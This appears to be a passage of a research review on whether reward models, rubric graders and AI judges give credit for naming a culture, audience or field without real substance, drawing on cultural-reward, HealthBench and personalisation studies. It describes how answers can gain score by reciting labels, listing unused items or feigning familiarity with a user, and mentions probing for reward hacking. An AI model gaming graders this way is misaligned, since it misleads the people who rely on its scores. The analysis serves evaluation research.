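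One of the smaller models also made a mistake that labels don't explain. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-7B compared two statements about visiting someone's home in China, both of which mention Chinese culture. According to one, guests are usually punctual, which the benchmark counts as correct. According to the other, they often arrive slightly late because punctuality seems too eager. The model chose the second and wrote that it offered more nuance and that the first lacked "cultural depth". This explanation may not reflect what decided the verdict, but an answer can evidently sound well informed about a culture for reasons other than naming it.

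### How far can one trust these percentages?

The generative models did not grade the answers in this test. To get a number that could move up or down, Zhang and colleagues instead calculated how likely each model would be to write the answer itself, given the question. This figure is a log probability, which adds up the logarithm of the probability of each successive token:

score = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

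Each token's probability depends on the question and all the tokens before it. The measure partly reflects quality, because a model that knows China well should assign a lower probability to a false claim about China. But it also reflects things that a grader might overlook or forgive. A small model may assign a very low probability to a Spanish reply to a Chinese question, and still grade that reply fairly when asked. The smaller models' large reactions to the language edit may therefore reflect what they tend to write more than how they judge.

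Length alone doesn't explain these score changes, although a longer answer usually has a lower total. The large and small Qwen2.5 models split text into the same tokens, so a translation has the same length for both. Yet translation changed one model's score by 39.1 percent and the other's by 5.2 percent in the opposite direction.

The sum also affects the comparison between label and concept, because changing the concept rewrites far more of the Chinese paragraph, so many more parts of the total can change. A smaller error, such as a wrong date for a festival, might have changed the score no more than the missing label did. This makes it less reassuring that all five models' scores responded more to substance than to the label.

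Zhang and colleagues checked the log probabilities against ordinary verdicts, using 400 samples from each of two benchmarks. The rank correlations ranged from 0.53 on CARB's values questions to 0.71 on general chat, with 0.69 on the knowledge questions, the domain used in the label test. This is moderate agreement, since 1 would mean that the two methods ranked everything in the same order and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. Because the correlations were calculated across a varied set of answers, they don't show that deleting a word from one answer would move both measures in the same way.

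None of this affects the classifiers, which produced their usual scores. The main doubt about their results concerns the language edit. A person who asks a question in Chinese and gets an answer in Spanish has good reason to be dissatisfied, so a reward model that lowers the score is doing what its users would want. Zhang and colleagues reply that some people do want an answer in a different language from their question. That's true, but nothing in their description of the edit suggests that the questions included such a request.

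In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the classifiers score translations of the same answers into ten languages. Better classifiers scored the translations more consistently, but all showed some language bias. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was most consistent when the question was in Chinese, while two classifiers built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. They suspect that the languages in each base model's training data cause this bias.

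*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tests four judges and four reward models for language bias, using professional translations of the same content in 22 languages. It reports a bias toward languages with less available text. An answer's language can therefore affect its score for reasons unrelated to culture, and pooling the effect of language with that of the country's name makes the label effect look larger than it is.

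The design has a further limit that matters for training. Zhang and colleagues removed labels from right answers but never added them to wrong ones, and adding them is the more harmful habit for a policy to learn. A reward model could give a good paragraph about collectivism the same score after "Chinese" is removed and still score a bad paragraph too highly when the word is added.

### Do better CARB scores lead to better answers?

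Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models that do well on CARB are more useful in practice, first using best-of-N selection. Four language models each wrote 16 answers to every question in three cultural tests, and each of 20 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The researchers then compared the reward models' ranking on CARB with their ranking by how well their selected answers did on the tests. The twelve rank correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, and ten were above 0.6. For M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated into many languages, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

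The real gap is probably smaller. The paper's appendix has a table for each of the two benchmarks, and both list how the language models performed with each reward model. The rankings differ between the tables, but they should be identical because a language model's performance can't depend on which benchmark it is later compared with. With the language model gemma-2-9b-it on one of the tests, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is third out of 20 in one table and last in the other.

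If one takes the performance rankings from the CARB table and uses them for both benchmarks, the correlations for gemma-2-9b-it come out as follows.

| Cultural test | CARB | M-RewardBench, as published | M-RewardBench, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| OMGEval | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| INCLUDE | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

CARB still predicts the results better on two of the three tests, but on BLEnD its advantage nearly disappears. The recalculation assumes the CARB table is the correct one, which the paper doesn't settle.

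The training experiment gives CARB stronger support. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model separately against 17 reward models, using 15,000 samples in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. The reward models' accuracy on CARB explained 68 percent of the variation in the trained models' ratings on BLEnD and 65 percent on OMGEval, compared with 2 and 4 percent for their accuracy on M-RewardBench.

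One entry in the results table looks wrong here too. It lists a reward model with an M-RewardBench accuracy of 31 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, and the model's name appears twice with different numbers. Leaving that entry out raises the share that M-RewardBench explains to 35 percent on BLEnD and 23 percent on OMGEval. CARB still explains about two thirds on both, so it remains clearly the better predictor.

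However, these correlations provide little evidence about whether reward models score by the label, because CARB accuracy reflects everything that helps a reward model pick the right answer, including general ability and command of the language. A reward model could judge answers about Chinese customs well, add a modest bonus for the word "Chinese", and still rank near the top on both CARB and the later tests.

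GPT-4o's 1-to-10 ratings of the BLEnD and OMGEval answers could hide such a bonus. If GPT-4o also gave credit for naming the culture, a policy that learned to add labels would appear to improve. That risk seems limited, because GPT-4o had a human reference answer to compare with and its ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators. INCLUDE avoids the problem by checking final answers for accuracy, and CARB's correlations with the best-of-N results on that benchmark were between 0.61 and 0.77.

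Zhang and colleagues also train a policy against one of the weaker reward models to look for reward hacking. They propose a method, Think-as-Locals, to make generative reward models less sensitive to surface features.

### Other tests from 2026

The label test covered ten openly available reward models with at most 72 billion parameters, and much stronger evaluators are now in use. Nobody seems to have published a replication of its four edits, on those evaluators or any others, or tried adding labels to wrong answers about a culture.

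General tests of evaluator bias tend not to check whether naming a culture affects the score. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for seven superficial biases: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. A cultural label could overlap with concreteness, since "In Japan" makes a statement more specific, but a general test of concreteness can't show whether the country's name has its own effect.

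Work on cultural reward models has mostly studied whose preferences a model predicts. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained to reflect the preferences of people in seven countries, with gains of up to 7 points over a baseline for minority groups. But matching a country's preferences more often doesn't show which features of the answers a reward model relies on.

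*DiSCo* (2026) tested language models that write answers, not evaluators. Its benchmark has 304 questions, each with four valid answers from different cultures, so a model's choices show which cultures it favours by default. In six language models, these preferences persisted even when the prompt named a culture and supplied facts about it. A judge is also a language model, given a grading prompt, and if it kept such preferences after learning the user's country, it could plausibly carry them into its grades. It might then reward an answer that names Japan but describes habits more common elsewhere.

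Better reward models may still score answers by the label. In the label test, the models that ranked higher on CARB reacted more to substance. But the two robust generative models were also about ten times larger than the other three, so we can't tell from five models whether cultural knowledge or size explains the result. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested leading open reward models on safety, moral norms, ethical reasoning and social bias. A model's rank on standard benchmarks predicted its accuracy on some of these tasks, but not its gender or occupational bias. The study also found that overall scores can hide opposite biases that cancel out. A reward model that scores answers too low for one country's name and too high for another's would also look neutral if researchers reported only the average.

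## Do rubric graders pay for naming things?

In medicine, rubric graders reward answers for naming things, as long as the things are specific. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical questions and rescoring them. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Naming only the topic changed the score by −0.4 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero. The edits named clinical items, not countries or audiences, so applying these results to context labels is an inference.

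### From a checklist to a score

With a reward model, one has to infer what earns points from the scores. With a rubric, one can read it off the criteria and their weights. Write w for a criterion's weight and s for the judge's mark, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The usual score is then:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria that describe undesirable behavior have negative weights, so meeting one subtracts points, whereas the variant that Mahmoud and colleagues use adds points for avoiding the behavior. A total below zero counts as zero. In the question about buying beer in Tokyo, if stating a wrong minimum age has a weight of −5, the wrong answer that begins "From a legal standpoint" drops from 7 points out of 10 to 2, while "No, he has to be 20" stays at 5.

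Because the formula only adds, easy criteria can make up for a hard one that the answer misses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives an example from its training data. A patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, including these four.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 |
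| Avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | 9 |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common after collisions | 7 |

On these criteria alone, a short answer that tells the patient to go to hospital at once if they feel faint or their abdomen swells earns 19 points, because it lists warning signs and commits to no diagnosis. Another short answer earns 24 points without warning the patient of anything: "You have neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Whiplash is common after a collision, though I can't be sure of the cause."

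The same can happen across the whole rubric. The criteria about recognising an emergency add up to 59 points, but an answer could fail all of them, meet all the others, and still score 75 out of 100.

The criterion about the accident is close to a context label. The patient has already mentioned the accident, so an answer can earn 8 points by repeating it. Describing whiplash, which is at least a possible cause of the neck pain, earns 7.

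The formula also doesn't account for difficulty. The expected score replaces each mark with the probability that the policy earns it. Raising that probability from 50 to 100 percent on an 8-point criterion adds 4 points out of 233, whether the criterion calls for clinical judgement or a repeated phrase. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that maximising this score does not favour the hard criteria. It presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what a training algorithm will do.

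### What do HealthBench's context criteria ask for?

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, each with its own rubric. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians across 60 countries developed. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) explains that each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. HealthBench uses the additive formula above.

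The conversations also fall into seven themes, several of which concern context. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the global health theme tests whether a model adapts its advice to places with different resources, norms and diseases. Another theme tests whether the model asks for important clinical details the user left out.

Some criteria about a user's situation are mention-style, meaning that an answer can satisfy them by naming something, without analysing or applying it. Others require advice that suits the user. HealthBench doesn't label its criteria this way, so the sorting below is a judgement based on their wording. Two of the examples come from *JHealthBench-L* and one from *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of how well HealthBench fits Japan.

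| User's situation | Criterion | Is a mention enough? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has suicidal thoughts | Gives a US or Russian hotline number | Yes, wherever the user lives | Hisada and colleagues, 2025 |
| Has chest pain and writes in Brazilian Portuguese | Gives Brazil's emergency numbers | Yes, and the numbers help if the user is in Brazil | Hisada and colleagues, 2026 |
| Writes only that their baby has a fever | Asks for the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or covers the likely cases | No | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
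| Is breastfeeding and groggy from an antidepressant | Loses points for recommending more caffeine | No, since mentioning breastfeeding doesn't avoid the penalty | Hisada and colleagues, 2026 |

Criteria that reward mentioning something can be sensible. For example, a patient with chest pain needs the emergency number. But the points depend on what the rubric's author listed, which may not be right for the person asking.

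*JHealthBench-L* adapts 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan and compares the adapted rubrics with plain machine translations. In the chest pain conversation, 18 models each wrote three answers in Japanese. The translated rubric still required Brazil's emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers earned its 9 points for the emergency call. The adapted rubric required Japan's number, 119, and 48 answers earned the points. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't give the number. The translated rubric would presumably have given the points to an answer that told someone in Japan to call a Brazilian number.

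The 2025 study describes a milder case. A model advised a Japanese user with diabetes to eat tofu and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans. The judge failed the answer on a criterion that listed foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. It objected that the answer left out these foods and didn't recommend extra protein to help the user feel full.

Such mismatches can affect many verdicts without changing the average much. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada and colleagues rescored identical answers to 44 conversations under both sets of rubrics. The judge changed its verdict on 17.7 percent of the criteria whose wording had changed, compared with 7.3 percent when it regraded unchanged criteria. Yet the 18 models' average score on the full benchmark rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ranking stayed much the same.

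The context awareness axis is also a poor measure of whether an answer suits a country. Of the 335 criteria the researchers classified as adaptations to Japanese healthcare, 282 belong to accuracy or completeness and only 42 to context awareness. A model could therefore score well on context awareness and still recommend medicines its user can't buy.

Rubrics, like answers, can name the local context without getting it right. A language model drafted the Japanese criteria and physicians corrected them. In the final independent review, physicians found five criteria that still rested on foreign assumptions, and in all five a Japanese term made the criterion look adapted. One draft, for instance, substituted a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

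### What did the edits show?

The experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 300 training prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models, rather than HealthBench's rubrics. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers in ways that resemble what trained policies do, and recorded how the reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Average change in score (out of 100) |
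|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Naming an item changed the score much more than the paraphrase did, with a 95 percent interval from 5.9 to 8.7 points. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, each is worth 3.3 points, so the gain equals about two criteria. That could be because the edit added several terms or because a single term matched overlapping criteria.

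Deleting the key advice should have lowered the score a lot, but the edited answer scored only 2 points below a paraphrase. Part of the reason may be that the advice satisfies just one of 30 criteria. The advice may also have appeared elsewhere in the answer, because the edit seems to have removed only one sentence. Or the judge may have inferred the advice from the remaining text. The first and third explanations would be faults in the evaluator, but the second would not.

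*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combines the two results and concludes that an answer scores higher if it drops the decision and adds a term. Adding the averages does suggest a net gain of 6.4 points, but this assumes that the two effects don't interact, and the reported edits change only one thing at a time.

The needless test drew no penalty because no criterion forbade it. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 RubricHub criteria by what the judge must check, then did the same for HealthBench. The shares below are percentages of total weight. Safety disclaimers, style and a few unclassified criteria make up the rest.

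| What the criterion checks | Example | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer mentions a topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| It lists particular items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| It states a specific fact | Explains how pregnancy dilutes the blood | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| It avoids errors or other unwanted content | Contains no incorrect medical statements | 8.6 | 22.5 |

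HealthBench gives much more weight to avoiding errors, so an answer might well lose points for a needless test. The categories are rough, however. For example, the model put a HealthBench criterion under "listing items" when it was about explaining how venous dermatitis overlaps with other skin conditions.

The table also suggests why naming an item earned credit but naming a topic did not. Criteria that ask for particular items have more than five times the weight of those that ask only for a topic. Another possible reason is that most answers already name their topic, so the edit had nothing to add.

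The result counts against the simplest worry about context labels, that any mention of the right subject raises the score. With these rubrics, the judge gave no detectable credit for just naming the topic, but it did give credit for recognisable items that the answer never used. A policy can learn to supply those too.

### Is the rubric at fault, or the judge?

A mention can earn points because the criterion requires only a mention, or because the judge accepts one when the criterion requires more. Mahmoud and colleagues studied the second problem. They collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used in training gave credit but none of three stronger judges did. In 21.1 percent of these, the training judge checked only that the answer was on the right broad topic. In another 32.9 percent, it gave credit for meeting one part of a criterion that required several.

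How often this happens depends on the judge. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3 percent of its verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B in 4.8 percent, measured against the majority verdict of the three stronger judges.

The judge's instructions can increase the reward for naming things. The grading prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used says that when a criterion contains words like "such as" or "including", an answer needs only one of the listed examples. If a criterion asks for practical ways to save electricity, such as lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, an answer that mentions only LED bulbs passes. HealthBench's own grading prompt has the same exception. It keeps the judge from failing good answers that use other examples, but it also lets a single name earn more credit.

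That exception can't explain the 7.3 points, because the training judge's prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* omits it and requires an answer to meet every part of a criterion. The gain from naming an item disappeared when the same criteria had to be met in groups, which suggests that the gain came from the way the score adds up criteria. But grouping would also stop a lenient verdict on one criterion from earning points by itself, so the judge's leniency could still explain the gain. Having a stronger judge rescore the edited answers would help separate the two explanations.

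Criteria that demand real adaptation are harder to grade, because grading them requires knowledge of what is right locally. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI evaluation in global health, attributes the gap between human and model judges mainly to contextual clinical knowledge. It suggests that adding Rwandan clinical guidelines and local disease data to the judge's prompt might narrow it.

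AI judges don't always do worse than people. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians on HealthBench's global health criteria. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.69 and the average physician 0.65. The comparison covered only three criteria, all general ones that physicians agreed on, so it is weak evidence of whether the model would recognise a wrong hotline number.

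### Why does naming pay in medicine but not in science?

The researchers repeated the naming edit on 300 training prompts in each of three other domains. For comparison, they also added correct, relevant material that no criterion required.

| Domain | Gain from naming an item | Gain from added substance | Naming as a share of substance | Naming edits that left the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
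| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% | 66 of 300 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 7%, not detectable | 71 of 300 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −8%, not detectable | 195 of 300 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the pattern to the kind of criteria each domain uses. Medical rubrics contain many mention-style criteria, which an answer can meet by naming something. A science criterion may instead require the answer to derive a threshold energy, the least energy at which a particle reaction can occur, from a conserved quantity. Naming that quantity doesn't supply the derivation, and nearly two thirds of the naming edits in science left the score unchanged.

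This is plausible, but the rubrics differ in other ways too. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while those in the other domains have 27 to 32 positive ones. A longer list gives an added name more chances to match a criterion. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the writing rubrics are about as long as the medical ones and naming produced no detectable gain in writing. Still, the paper acknowledges that four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric's design. A direct test would be to rewrite one domain's mention-style criteria to require analysis, then repeat the naming edit.

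The 32 percent means that adding substance raised the score about three times as much as adding a name. But the substance edit probably added far more text, so a name may raise the score as much per word, or more. Naming also takes less knowledge than writing several correct sentences.

If no criterion asked for the added substance, a judge applying the rubric strictly should have given it no credit, yet it earned between 10.8 and 22.7 points. Some of it may have met criteria by accident. The judge may also have accepted near matches, as the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues studied often did. Whatever the reason, adding relevant material raised the score in every domain, including science, where adding names did not.

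Both kinds of addition made answers less focused. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked whether each answer included only helpful material and avoided repetition, the share that passed fell by 17 to 29 percentage points after the naming edit and by 25 to 38 after the substance edit. In medicine, the names raised the reward and lowered the pass rate by 17 points. So a name that the answer doesn't use can do some harm even when the rest of the answer is correct.

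### Would a country's name earn points too?

Whether naming the context earns points depends on which of the two naming edits it resembles. For a question about Japan, "In Japan" repeats the topic, and on this evidence it should earn about nothing unless a criterion asks for something like it, as the one about the car accident does. The name of a Japanese agency, festival or hotline is more like the concrete items that earned 7.3 points, so a rubric is more likely to reward scattered local names than the name of the country. This remains an inference until someone repeats the edits with countries and audiences in place of clinical items.

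The edits also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, which is the comparison that matters most for context labels. But one consequence follows from the additive formula without an experiment. Each criterion contributes its own weight, whatever the marks on the others, so if a criterion gives 8 points for a mention and the judge marks it independently, the mention adds 8 points whether the answer is right or wrong. The rubric can subtract points for the error only if its author included a separate criterion for it.

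## Does the same happen when an answer names its audience or its field?

The effect of naming the audience depends on the judge. Several open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) give higher ratings to answers that mention facts about the user. One leading proprietary judge is nearly neutral, and another rates such answers lower. These results come from comparing ordinary answers, so other differences may explain part of them. For fields such as law and finance, nobody seems to have added or removed the field's name in an answer and rescored it. The closest evidence concerns jargon and the reasons models give for professional decisions.

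### Answers that recite the user's profile

Many AI assistants store facts about each user in a profile, such as "is a student" or "has two children". An assistant can use the profile without mentioning it, for instance by suggesting cheap meals to a student. It can also mention the fact, as in "Since you're a student, here are some meals." The opening clause is a context label that names the audience, but the meals may not be cheap.

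Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared personalised and generic answers using user profiles drawn from real conversations. Three annotators chose which facts about a user should affect the answer to a new prompt. Language models then wrote one answer with those facts and one without. The annotators and five AI judges rated 80 such pairs, once for each fact, on a scale from 1 (strongly favouring the generic answer) to 5 (strongly favouring the personalised one), with 3 as neutral.

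People gave an average rating of 3.18, and in 54.6 percent of cases they rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one. All five judges gave higher average ratings, from 3.41 for Gemma-4-31B to 4.02 for Llama-3.3-70B.

To see whether answers got some of this credit for reciting facts, the researchers had GPT-5.4 pick out the ones that explicitly mentioned a relevant fact, then compared their average rating with that of the other answers. People rated the answers with a mention 0.03 points higher, which is almost no difference. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower, but several open-weight judges rated them higher.

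Zhang, Liu and August suggest that judges overrate personalised answers partly because they reward visible personalisation. That may be true of the open-weight judges, but it can't explain why the other two also overrated personalised answers, since they gave no bonus for a mention.

They also found that the models that recited facts most often as writers tended to reward reciting most as judges. The rank correlation was 0.90, but it rests on only five models, and two random rankings of five match at least that closely about 4 percent of the time. The study also sorted existing answers rather than editing them. Because answers that recite the profile come disproportionately from models that recite a lot, a judge could be rewarding some other habit of those models.

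The annotators were rating on behalf of strangers, and their ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.33. The judges' correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) instead asked the users of a personalised research assistant what they liked. It matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, then asked four judges to predict the user's reaction. Always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time, and the judges did no better than that. The test didn't isolate recital, so it can't show whether recital misled the judges.

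### Pretending to know the user

A model can also refer to a user profile it was never given. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. For comparison, they collected answers written with no such instruction and answers written in a warm style. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the answers to 100 prompts for quality and for personalisation. It rated personalisation three times: with no profile to check against, with a randomly chosen list of traits, and with a description of a fictional person.

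| Instruction to the writer | Quality | Personalisation, no profile | Personalisation, list of traits | Personalisation, fictional person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Write as if you know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

Without a profile, pretending to know the user raised the personalisation score by 7 points, even though the judge rated the answers as worse. The judge had no information showing that the familiarity was fake.

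With a profile, scores rose by less than 1 point. When the profile was a list of traits, warmth raised scores slightly more than pretended familiarity did, so that rise may have little to do with reciting the context. When the profile was a fictional person, pretended familiarity raised scores more than warmth did, but those scores include an average of 0.81. The scale supposedly runs from 1 to 10, so that average is possible only if the judge sometimes gave zero or the researchers counted failed ratings as zero.

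If a developer adds the quality and personalisation scores together, whether pretending raises or lowers the total depends on the profile. Pretending raises the total from 9.96 to 15.35 with no profile, but lowers it from 12.93 to 11.94 with the list of traits and from 8.87 to 8.24 with the fictional person. These totals are only an illustration, since Spohn and colleagues didn't combine the scores this way.

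Some developers deliberately reward reasoning that explicitly links an answer to the user's profile. *PRISM* (2026) gives the instructions for a judge that supplies rewards during reinforcement learning. A correct choice earns 0.5 if the reasoning fits the profile and 0.3 if the reasoning departs from it somewhat. In the example, a user under pressure at work wants more time with their children and asks for a leisure activity, and the reference answer is badminton. A model that picks badminton but discusses only the benefits of the sport itself should get 0.3, because it doesn't explain how exercise could relieve stress or include the family.

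The recommended activity is the same either way, so 40 percent of the maximum reward depends on what the model writes about the user. The instructions ask for an analysis of the link, not just a mention, but a lenient judge might accept "Badminton is great for busy parents". Under the same instructions, an incorrect answer is supposed to earn nothing, so writing about the user should add points only when the choice is correct.

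### When judges are told to penalise recital

Other researchers treat needlessly reciting the context as a fault and tell their judges to look for it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate answers from 1 to 5, with 5 for an answer with no unnecessary references to the user's profile. They tested 13 models, with and without user information, on questions that don't depend on who is asking. On average, the models did 45.9 percent worse on this kind of fault when they had the information.

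*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for questions unrelated to anything in the user's profile. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.94 out of 100 without a memory of the user. It scored 77.61 with a simple system for retrieving past conversations and 37.97 with a more elaborate one, MemU. The first score is expected, because a model with no memory has no personal details to bring in. The other two show that models with memory often bring in such details when the question doesn't call for them.

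Neither benchmark shows that evaluators taught the models to do this. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) proposes a different cause, the tendency of language models to reuse and extend whatever text they are given. If a stored preference is in the prompt, some of it may appear in the answer whether or not repeating it was ever rewarded.

Judges seem much better at spotting needless recital than at predicting what people will like. In the same work, a GPT-4.1 judge and two human annotators following identical guidelines had an agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Clear instructions probably explain much of this agreement. But a judge can also penalise recital too heavily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have done so, with a 0.39-point penalty where people were close to indifferent.

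### Measuring the reader's difficulty with a formula

Whether an answer is right for a country often depends on facts that someone can look up, but whether it is right for an audience depends more often on how well it suits them. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 cases in which users of a Chinese AI assistant reacted badly to an answer. Factual errors accounted for 6.8 percent of the cases, while wordy answers, misunderstood intentions and unfinished tasks together made up 63.8 percent.

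One part of suitability, how hard a text is to read, doesn't need a judge. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level is a well-known formula that estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A beginner couldn't use this description of an index fund: "It replicates a capitalisation-weighted benchmark while minimising tracking error." It has 10 words and 24 syllables, which gives a grade of 16.6, or university level. A plainer answer has a grade of 5.5: "It buys shares in all the companies on a list, so you earn about what the whole list earns."

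Putting the label "As you are a beginner, here is a simple explanation" back in front of the difficult description lowers the grade from 16.6 to 11.9, because the label consists mostly of short words, which bring down the average. The description is as hard as before. So even a formula that doesn't take the audience into account can reward this label, unless the tester leaves it out of the calculation.

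With that precaution, the formula could help test evaluators. A researcher would write an easy and a difficult explanation, add the beginner label to one copy of each, and score all four. The formula would confirm which explanation is easier without another model's opinion. It would not show whether an explanation is correct, and it can wrongly rate technical terms made of short words, such as "bond yield", as easy.

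### Jargon

Besides flattery and list formatting, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon. Using RATE's double rewriting, they had GPT-4o adapt answers to 100 general questions for a technically proficient audience and then put the results back into plain language. In their example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes a sentence in which physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

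Across all five features tested, evaluators preferred the exaggerated version in over 60 percent of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 40 percent. For jargon, however, reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs and people chose it in 20.9 percent, and the two disagreed in more than half.

The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5 percent of pairs. This near-even split is a problem because people chose the plain version about four times out of five. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed in about 49 percent of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). On jargon, the reward models followed human preferences no better than unrelated choices would have.

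The training data may explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data behind these reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, people preferred that answer 54.4 percent of the time. Answers with jargon may also be more detailed or more accurate, and people may have chosen them for that reason. When the rewriting isolated the jargon, most people rejected it. A reward model trained on the original pairs could easily have learned to score jargon itself highly.

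Jargon and domain labels both signal a field of expertise, and an answer can contain either without being right. But a label such as "From a legal standpoint" names the field in plain words, and deleting it doesn't change the rest of the answer. Jargon usually doesn't name the field, runs through the whole answer and makes it harder to read. People may reject jargon for that difficulty, which the label doesn't add. An evaluator could also tolerate jargon because it associates technical words with detail, yet give no credit for naming a field. The gap between 47.5 and 20.9 percent therefore can't be used to estimate a domain label's effect.

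The human raters were members of the public judging answers to general questions. A cardiologist asking about blood pressure might instead prefer the technical version, and for that reader the jargon could be part of the useful content.

### Right action, missing reasons

Professional advice can be right for the field without naming the field's rules. Suppose a client asks a solicitor about their chances at trial, and the chances are worse than the client hopes. The solicitor should say so, and a model could reach that conclusion from general honesty, without knowing any rule of legal practice.

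In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) score the action a model recommends separately from the justification it states. They wrote 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, and used 24 professional and official documents to decide what a professional should do. Twelve models answered each scenario ten times. A panel of three AI judges then compared each recommended action with this reference and classified the stated justification.

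The models' actions averaged 95.9 percent, with half credit for partial matches. Only 46.1 percent of the classified justifications used the right professional framework. Another 42.1 percent relied on a general principle such as honesty, and 10.7 percent on ordinary moral intuition. The models differed far more in their reasons than in their actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used the right framework in 76.9 percent of its answers and Gemma 2 27B in 25.6 percent, but their actions scored 97.0 and 95.9 percent. An evaluator that gave extra credit for citing professional rules would give these two models very different scores, even though they act almost alike.

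The more worrying combination is a fitting justification with the wrong action. The paper doesn't report how often this occurs, but averaged over the 12 models, about 1.8 percent of the actions clearly contradicted the reference, so at most that share of answers can have combined the right framework with a clearly wrong action. Counting partial matches as wrong raises the limit to about 6.5 percent. The opposite mismatch is far more common, because about 93.5 percent of the actions fully matched the reference, so at least close to half of all answers must have recommended the right action without citing the right framework.

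A second set of 144 scenarios varied how clearly the text named the profession. Models scored 89.1 percent when the text named it clearly and 88.1 percent when they had to infer it. Naming a country made a much larger difference in the questions about local knowledge. The result shows that models can usually recognise a profession from the facts. But the label was in the scenario, not in the answer, so the result doesn't show whether a judge would give an answer more credit for naming the profession.

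The judges' instructions make such an effect possible. An answer counts as using the right professional framework if it "names or clearly paraphrases" one, so a citation alone could be enough. Each judge also scored the action and categorized the justification in the same reply, so a reference to medical ethics might lead to a more lenient score for the action. Nobody has checked whether this happens. The judges agreed fairly well on actions but not on justifications. Command A found the right framework in 28.9 percent of answers, while GPT-5.6 Luna found it in 50.6 percent.

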